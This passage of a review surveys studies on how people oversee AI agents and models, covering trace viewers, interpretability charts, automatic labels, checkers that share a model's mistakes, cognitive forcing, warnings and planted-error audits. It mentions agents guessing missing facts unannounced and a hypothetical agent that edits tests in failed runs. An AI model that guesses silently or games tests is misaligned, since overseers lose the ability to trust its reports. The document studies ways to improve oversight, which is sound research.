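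*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative test so far. In each of its three studies, 12 people used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. In the first, participants asked it to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed.

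In the second study, participants judged finished tasks with three new displays:

| Display | Accurate when the agent was wrong | Accurate when the agent was right |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 92% |
| Text linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Checklist of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% |

People who wrongly accepted an answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that the agent visited the right website, but not that it misread the page. The tasks differed between displays, though, so harder tasks may explain some of the gap.

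The final study tested an improved version of the checklist. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. When people missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than before, by 0.85 standard deviations. With 12 participants, the study may have been too small to detect a useful gain in accuracy. Even without such a gain, a tool that makes people faster and more confident would probably have earned good ratings in a satisfaction survey.

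### Experts who misread the charts

Trained professionals can also misunderstand such displays. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools that chart how each input affects a model's predictions, for single cases and across a whole dataset. The model used census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000. The researchers planted typical faults in the data, such as changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age.

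Eleven data scientists explored the model and answered questions aimed at six problems. On average they noticed 2.5 of the problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Four of the 11 caught the problem with age, and only one noticed that a job category appeared under three names. Yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant concluded that the spike at age 38 "makes sense" despite admitting to not knowing the reason for it.

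The researchers then surveyed 197 more people with experience in machine learning. About half saw scrambled charts, in which the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, so they hadn't ignored what the charts showed, but they rated the model just as ready for use as the others did. About two-thirds of all participants rated it above neutral. At most 5.6% could accurately explain what the score on any type of chart meant, and around half didn't understand it at all.

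Participants who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model, which suggests that better training or simpler charts could help. One of the two tools was also easier to read. But everyone had charts, so the study can't show whether people would have found more faults without them. Kaur et al. (2024) cite several later studies in which people also misused such tools or trusted them too much.

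### What a summary can hide

When a model writes a chart's labels, the chart itself may be wrong, so even someone who reads it correctly can be misled. Viewers can't tell from a label such as "agent checked its work (120 runs)" whether the model classified those runs correctly. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared automatic labels with a researcher's own reading. The labels matched in all 67 cases on whether an agent's final answer was correct, but were much less reliable on whether the agent had actually verified its answer.

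Simple agreement hid that weakness because the researcher found no real verification in 75 of 81 runs. A program that always answered "no" would have agreed with the researcher 93% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, and the real detector scored 0.29. It might do better on ordinary runs, since the researcher deliberately picked many difficult ones.

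Links to the evidence help only if they lead back to the original text. Transluce warns that each step in a Docent analysis can cite only the material it received directly. If the grouping step received summaries, its citations lead to those summaries, and a misreading in one can look like confirmation. *Insights Generator* (2026) sets a stricter rule, instructing its AI investigators to support each finding with at least eight exact quotations, each with the number of its run. An overseer can use these quotations to catch invented evidence, but not to find evidence the investigators passed over.

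A ranking can also hide errors by steering reviewers away from the items that contain them. *EviSearch* (2026) extracts data from clinical trial reports and sends people the table cells on which two AI agents disagree. These cells made up 15.6% of the total and contained 40% of the errors. In a table of 1,000 cells with 83 errors, a reviewer would open 156 cells and find about 33 of the errors. The other 50 or so would stay in unopened cells, where both agents may have made the same mistake.

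The ranking was still useful. Reviewing the queue raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of cells at random. But unlike the ranking, a random sample of the cells outside the queue shows how many errors remain there. If an overseer opens 60 of those cells at random and finds no errors, the error rate outside the queue is probably below 5%. Opening a few random cells in addition to the queue takes little effort and tests the ranking.

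### Two proposals for better displays

Two position papers from 2026 argue for designing displays around the overseer. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, claim that overseeing agents weakens the attention and skills needed to oversee them. Users approve request after request until they stop reading them. If developers then treat those approvals as signs of success, training can favor plans that are easy to skim.

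Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people record their own view first, letting them review related actions as a batch, comparing an agent's summary with its raw log, and planting known errors to check whether overseers are still paying attention. They argue that better tools alone won't solve the problem, because no interface can make up for exhausting shifts or a lack of expertise. That is a fair point, but their evidence that using agents erodes skills relies partly on personal accounts and early studies, and they present their proposals as a starting point for research.

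*Healthy skepticism in AI* (Marai, Baaden and colleagues, 2026) argues that designers of AI visualizations have mostly tried to increase trust, assuming that users are reluctant. It describes doctors who unconditionally trusted a cancer model's predictions, including some that the researchers knew were wrong. The system offered a gallery of similar patients for checking a prediction, but only the people who had helped build it saw much value in it. Users who already trust a model have little reason to explore, so the paper recommends making warnings visible without a click. One design uses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to indicate how much data supports a recommendation, and shows a second prediction from a simpler method beside it.

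Marai and colleagues want warnings to be unobtrusive, while Mitchell and her co-authors want some deliberate obstacles. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also favors some friction, but warns that too many requests lead people to approve them automatically. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) suggests flagging the places where an agent departs from what the user asked for, which would at least direct doubt toward likely problems. A display that encourages doubt about everything might only raise people's threshold for accepting outputs, so that they reject more good ones too. Neither position paper includes an experiment that could rule this out.

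### The missing experiment

Controlled evidence on these tools is scarce. Most of the tests above involved 12 people or fewer, and the study of 24 students didn't check the students' conclusions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what overseers detect, how well they intervene, how long they take and how hard they work. A better experiment could start with about 2,000 agent transcripts in which specialists have established how often certain behaviors occur, including some behaviors that the researchers planted.

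Overseers would then judge statements about the agent, such as "It edits the tests in more than 5% of failed runs". Half of the statements would be false. One randomly chosen group would have the transcripts and a plain text search, and another would also have the viewer, with the same amount of time for both. The researchers would score the viewer's automatic report without any human input and use the result as the deference baseline. Some of the report's summaries should be wrong, so that the researchers can see whether people notice. To limit criteria drift, everyone should read 20 transcripts and agree on definitions before starting.

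With 60 people in each group and 40 statements per person, the margin of error on a difference in d′ would be about ±0.16 if the judgments were independent, and somewhat larger in practice. The software should also record which transcripts people open. If people miss a behavior because the viewer never led them to the right transcript, the ranking should be improved. A better ranking won't help people who opened the right transcript and still believed a wrong label.

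## Why do some aids mislead, and which designs prevent it?

An overseer can believe a wrong label because checking it takes too long, because the software that produced it makes the same mistakes as the model under review, or because the display draws attention elsewhere. A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. For example, making people think harder won't help if they have no way to check the answer.

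### What a check costs

The clearest evidence on effort comes from a maze task. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) asked online workers which of four exits a maze led to. (This is a different study from the one on Codex, which has the same first author.) A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could catch the mistake.

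The mazes were 10, 25 or 50 squares on a side. In the two smaller sizes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, but in the largest, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. The researchers suggest that a small maze is easy to solve by eye, so the path saves no work, while in a large maze tracing a colored line is much quicker than searching.

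The researchers also tried giving the same path in words ("left, up, right, up"). People accepted more wrong exits than with the highlighted path, and about as many as with no explanation. The words contained the same information as the line, so the difference must come from the effort of using it. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong exit, but it came close to giving them the answer, because the researchers already knew where every wrong path failed.

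Rewards mattered too. In a further experiment, 114 people solved large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the bonus was larger. A rough calculation may explain why. If one suggestion in five is wrong, a check that always finds and fixes the mistake earns a fifth of the bonus on average, which is 0.2 cents or 10 cents. At the basic pay in these studies, $4 for 20 minutes, that equals 0.6 or 30 seconds of work. Nobody can check a large maze in 0.6 seconds, so skipping the check for 1 cent was a sensible choice.

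Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a strategic decision rather than an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. Raters paid per label have a similar incentive to overrely, because every careful check loses them money. But errors in the study's mazes are easier to spot than most errors in a chatbot's answer, where few claims have a test as clear as whether a line crosses a wall.

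### Explanations that allow a check

Fok and Weld (2023) argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only if it lets the person verify the answer. They compare the useful cases to mathematical puzzles whose solutions may take an enormous search to find but are quick to check. In their view, whether the explanation faithfully describes the model's reasoning is largely irrelevant to this purpose.

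One paper lists 29 tasks from published studies and classifies only five as having explanations that let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either did alone. Of the other 24 tasks, 21 showed no such gain. In the remaining three, people also did better than either alone when they saw just the AI's answers and confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing.

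Fok and Weld sorted studies whose results were already public, so this pattern isn't an independent test of the theory. One of the five successes, Bowman's chatbot experiment, is also doubtful because participants may have improved mainly by copying the model's answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves.

The theory makes sense of several earlier results. Knowing that a classifier gave weight to the word "superb" doesn't settle whether the reviewer liked the beer, but a quotation from a trusted source can settle a factual claim. This fits the success of the evidence-only display in the Gemini study. Fok and Weld add that a check may work in only one direction. A valid path proves that a maze has a way out, but a broken path doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, a biography can confirm that Marie Curie's 1911 prize was for chemistry, but a search that finds no support for a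 claim doesn't show that it is false.

### Aids that repeat the model's mistakes

An aid can mislead people when it shares the errors of the model it checks. Highlights based on the model's own probabilities are the extreme case, because they leave the model's misconceptions unmarked. Using a second model as the checker reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because models from different companies learn from much of the same public text.

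The damage can be large even when the checker is good. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements, 10 of them wrong, and a checker flags 80% of false statements and 10% of true ones. If the checker's misses are unrelated to the chatbot's mistakes, it flags 8 of the 10 errors and 9 of the 90 true statements. Of the 83 unflagged statements, 2 are wrong, an error rate of 2.4%.

If the checker shares half of the chatbot's misconceptions, it passes the five errors they cause and flags 80% of the other five. That leaves 6 errors among 87 unflagged statements, or 6.9%, which is almost three times the rate an overseer would expect from the checker's advertised 80%.

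A test with planted errors won't reveal this. The model didn't make those errors, so a checker that gets the same things wrong as the model can still catch the full 80% of them. A fairer test uses mistakes the model made, with correct answers from another source.

People can help judge AI outputs because they make different mistakes than a model does. But that benefit shrinks once they read the checker's verdict, because their own judgment is then partly based on it.

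### Errors that the display leaves unmarked

Highlights can also cause harm when every one of them is correct. Suppose a highlighter marks a share *s* of the errors in a text, and overseers catch a share *a* of the marked errors and a share *b* of the unmarked ones. In total they catch

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

This has to exceed *u*, the share they would catch without highlights, or the aid has made them worse at finding errors.

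Suppose people catch half of all errors unaided (*u* = 0.5). A highlighter marks half of the errors (*s* = 0.5), and people catch 80% of those (*a* = 0.8), but they skim everything else and catch only 10% of the unmarked errors (*b* = 0.1). They now catch 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 of all errors, which is fewer than they caught unaided. They would probably still like the tool, because they would remember the errors it helped them find.

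The result depends heavily on how carefully people still read the unmarked text. Setting the total equal to *u* gives the share of errors that the highlighter must mark to break even, (*u* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*):

| Unmarked errors still caught (*b*) | All errors caught, if half are marked | Share the highlighter must mark to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65% | None |
| 30% | 55% | 40% |
| 20% | 50% | 50% |
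| 10% | 45% | 57% |
| 0% | 40% | 63% |

If people catch 30% of the unmarked errors instead of 10%, the share of all errors they catch rises by 10 percentage points. To get the same gain from a better highlighter, a developer would have to raise the share of errors it marks from 50% to about 64%.

These figures are invented, but the same formula gives a break-even share of about 93% for the computer in Skitka's flight simulator. Experiments on highlighted AI text would be much more informative if they reported *a* and *b* separately.

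False flags do harm that the formula leaves out. Each one takes time to clear, and an overseer may "correct" a statement that was right. Many false flags may also lower *a*, because people stop believing the flags.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Designers can protect people's independent opinions by asking for them before showing the machine's answer. This is an example of *cognitive forcing*, a design that interrupts people so that they can't accept the answer automatically.

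In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs. Online participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with figures on carbohydrates and flavor, but in a quarter of cases it failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrate. In one design, people answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two of the designs.

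| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

On meals where the AI's advice was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing that advice. They would still have done much better on those meals without any AI.

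Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have lowered accuracy on the meals where the AI was right. These were three-quarters of the meals, and the averages imply that people found the right ingredient on about 72% of them with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing, so they rejected some good advice as well. Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong advice by 16 points, more than the drop of about 5 points on good advice. This hints that it helped people tell good advice from bad, although the 5-point figure is a rough estimate from rounded averages. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex.

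A delay or a button did about as well as answering first, and the three designs did not differ significantly. The study therefore supports answering first less strongly than people sometimes assume.

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues found no benefit from having physicians answer before seeing the AI's answer (*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, *npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). In their experiment, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten sounds to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half of the physicians saw the AI's answer before they listened. The others classified each sound alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their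 own.

Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The aided physicians did worse than the AI in the first block. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided physicians, so they never outperformed both.

Having physicians answer before they saw the AI's answer made no significant difference overall (p = 0.716). In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The effect varied significantly between blocks (p = 0.037), but with 24 people in each group, the gap in the last block alone could be chance (p is about 0.09, estimated from the published averages). Answering first doesn't appear to have helped, and it's unclear whether it did harm.

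In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to its answer gave up a correct one. Physicians' accuracy before seeing the AI's answer had not declined across the blocks, but their confidence had, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only six of the 48 reported noticing on their own that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

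The study has three weaknesses. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. The last block is hard to interpret because the sound and its picture came from different recordings. Also, few real systems fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

The two experiments may have had different results because the AI's answers were easier to check in one than in the other. Someone who has noticed the bread in a photograph can see at once that the AI overlooked it. A faint heart murmur is ambiguous, and listening again may not resolve a disagreement with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate. If this explanation is right, answering first helps people form an opinion but doesn't give them evidence to defend it.

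Other results are also mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites a study in which 373 people made psychiatric judgments about the risk of violence. Three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. The paper also cites research in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw the whole solution.

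*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on a task closer to everyday chatbot use. The 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Before the review, some people had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people who considered changes (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who answered no questions, so the gap may be due as much to harm from the question about changes as to benefit from the question about assumptions. Participants rated the question about changes as more helpful.

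The paper's fuller statistical model is hard to interpret because, as written, it contradicts the simpler results on both the questions and the tasks. The contradiction would make sense if the researchers had mistakenly entered inaccurate feedback as the outcome. In that case, looking for assumptions would be associated with lower odds of inaccurate feedback than having no questions (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

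### Fewer people say "I don't know"

An overseer who can't judge an output should be able to say so, so that someone better qualified can check it. AI advice seems to make people less willing to admit they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people, who were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. The researchers chose questions that their AI, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

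In the first experiment, people gave no answer to 36% of the questions when they had no AI and to 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with prepared AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Three further experiments added money for some participants, who earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The last two reminded them of this at every question. They differed mainly in whether people had to ask for the AI's answer or saw it automatically:

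| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatic, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatic, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with AI did a little better when mistakes cost them money. They declined to answer more often, were right more often, and asked for advice on fewer of the six questions (4.5 instead of 5.3). But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and were right less often.

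People could have been delegating sensibly, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they can't have been because the advice was usually wrong. Participants didn't know it was wrong, and a chatbot that answers ordinary film questions well gives people some reason to trust it on the study's questions. A right answer gained 10 cents and a wrong one lost 10 cents, so answering made sense for anyone who believed the AI was more than 50% likely to be right.

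In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were badly overconfident. They rated their confidence at 76 out of 100 on average but got only 10% of the questions right, while people without AI or money at stake rated theirs at 30 and got 28% right. As the researchers acknowledge, it is still untested whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. If they do, a developer would lose a useful signal, since the items that raters can't judge are the ones that most need an expert.

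Money also reduced overreliance in the mazes, but in the Gemini study a bonus didn't protect raters from misleading verdicts. Incentives can get people to use a check they would otherwise skip and to consider advice more carefully, but they can't supply evidence that is missing from the display.

Outside the laboratory, some incentives favor agreeing with AI. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research finding that doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit if they disagreed with AI. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, however well the screen shows the AI's uncertainty.

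### Warnings

General warnings have a poor record. They did not stop Skitka's students or the raters in the Gemini study from following wrong cues.

Warnings about a particular case look more promising. One such warning removed the significant harm from showing people the apartment-pricing formula. In a randomized trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested another on 72 physicians with training in AI (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The light reflected the average rating from three language models of different families.

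Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is a real improvement in a realistic task, but the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Because the light shows a verdict from other models, physicians could have scored higher by following it without judging any better themselves. Comparing their scores with those of someone who simply followed the light would settle whether their own judgment improved.

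The planted errors are a further reason for caution. Using three families of models is a sensible defense against shared mistakes, but the three models are unlikely to make the same errors that researchers inserted into ChatGPT's answers. The light may well miss more of the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and a green light on a wrong diagnosis could be worse than no light.

### Training and practice on known errors

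Teaching people about AI doesn't reliably stop them from following it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial with 44 physicians. According to the healthcare newsletter AI-Rx, the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to spot their errors and how to keep their own judgment independent. Half then saw ChatGPT suggestions with errors in three of six cases, and the other half saw suggestions without errors. The newsletter reports that wrong suggestions still swayed physicians, even though they were free to ignore the AI.

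But all of the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether automation bias would have been worse without it, only that 20 hours of training doesn't eliminate the bias. Whether the training helps would be worth testing, since it took the 44 physicians a total of 880 hours.

Practice with immediate feedback has better support. It raised accuracy by about 10 points in the Czech experiment on recognizing AI text, and raters in the Gemini study improved with practice alone. To provide feedback, experts must spend time confirming the errors in the practice outputs beforehand. If half of the practice examples are wrong when only a tenth of real outputs are, trainees may also learn to reject too many correct outputs.

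An employer can also plant known errors in ordinary work to measure whether raters are still checking, as Mitchell and her co-authors propose. Twenty planted errors among 400 items take up 5% of a rater's time. If the rater catches 12, the estimated catch rate is 60%, plus or minus about 21 points. One batch is therefore enough to spot a rater who has stopped reading, but not to compare two careful raters. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than the errors a model makes.

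### Showing the aid only on some cases

The simplest form of selective display is a button that people press when they want advice. The film experiments suggest that the button changes little. When no money was at stake, people pressed it for more than five of the six questions, and they said "I don't know" about as rarely as people who saw the advice automatically.

A developer can instead decide when the aid appears. If an aid raises accuracy by *g* points when it is right and lowers it by *l* when it is wrong, it breaks even when it is right on a share *l* / (*g* + *l*) of cases. The published results of several experiments give very different thresholds:

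| Aid | Gain when right (*g*) | Loss when wrong (*l*) | Share of cases on which it must be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Shi and colleagues) | 7.3 | 16.1 | 69% |
| Smaller questions (Shi and colleagues) | 11.5 | 14.4 | 56% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts (Jain and colleagues) | about 15 | about 17 | 53% |
| ChatGPT's explanation (Si and colleagues) | 26 | 14 | 35% |

For example, a developer could hide candidate answers whenever the model's confidence implies less than a 69% chance that they are right. This requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones, which the scores on the deception transcripts did not. Hybridization may work better than selective display where the aid is nearly always right, so selective display is most useful between those cases and the ones where the aid does harm.

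If an aid appears only when the model is confident, people will learn to agree when they see it, which could increase *l* and raise the threshold. They will also learn to be careful when it is absent, which may be useful.

Hiding the aid at random avoids that problem and makes its effect measurable. Suppose a company removes the aid from a random tenth of its cases and has experts check a sample of cases with and without it. If the aid adds 5 points of accuracy, removing it from those cases lowers overall accuracy by half a point. But the company learns how well its overseers judge without the aid, which it needs to know to tell whether the aid still helps after the model, the checker or the staff have changed.
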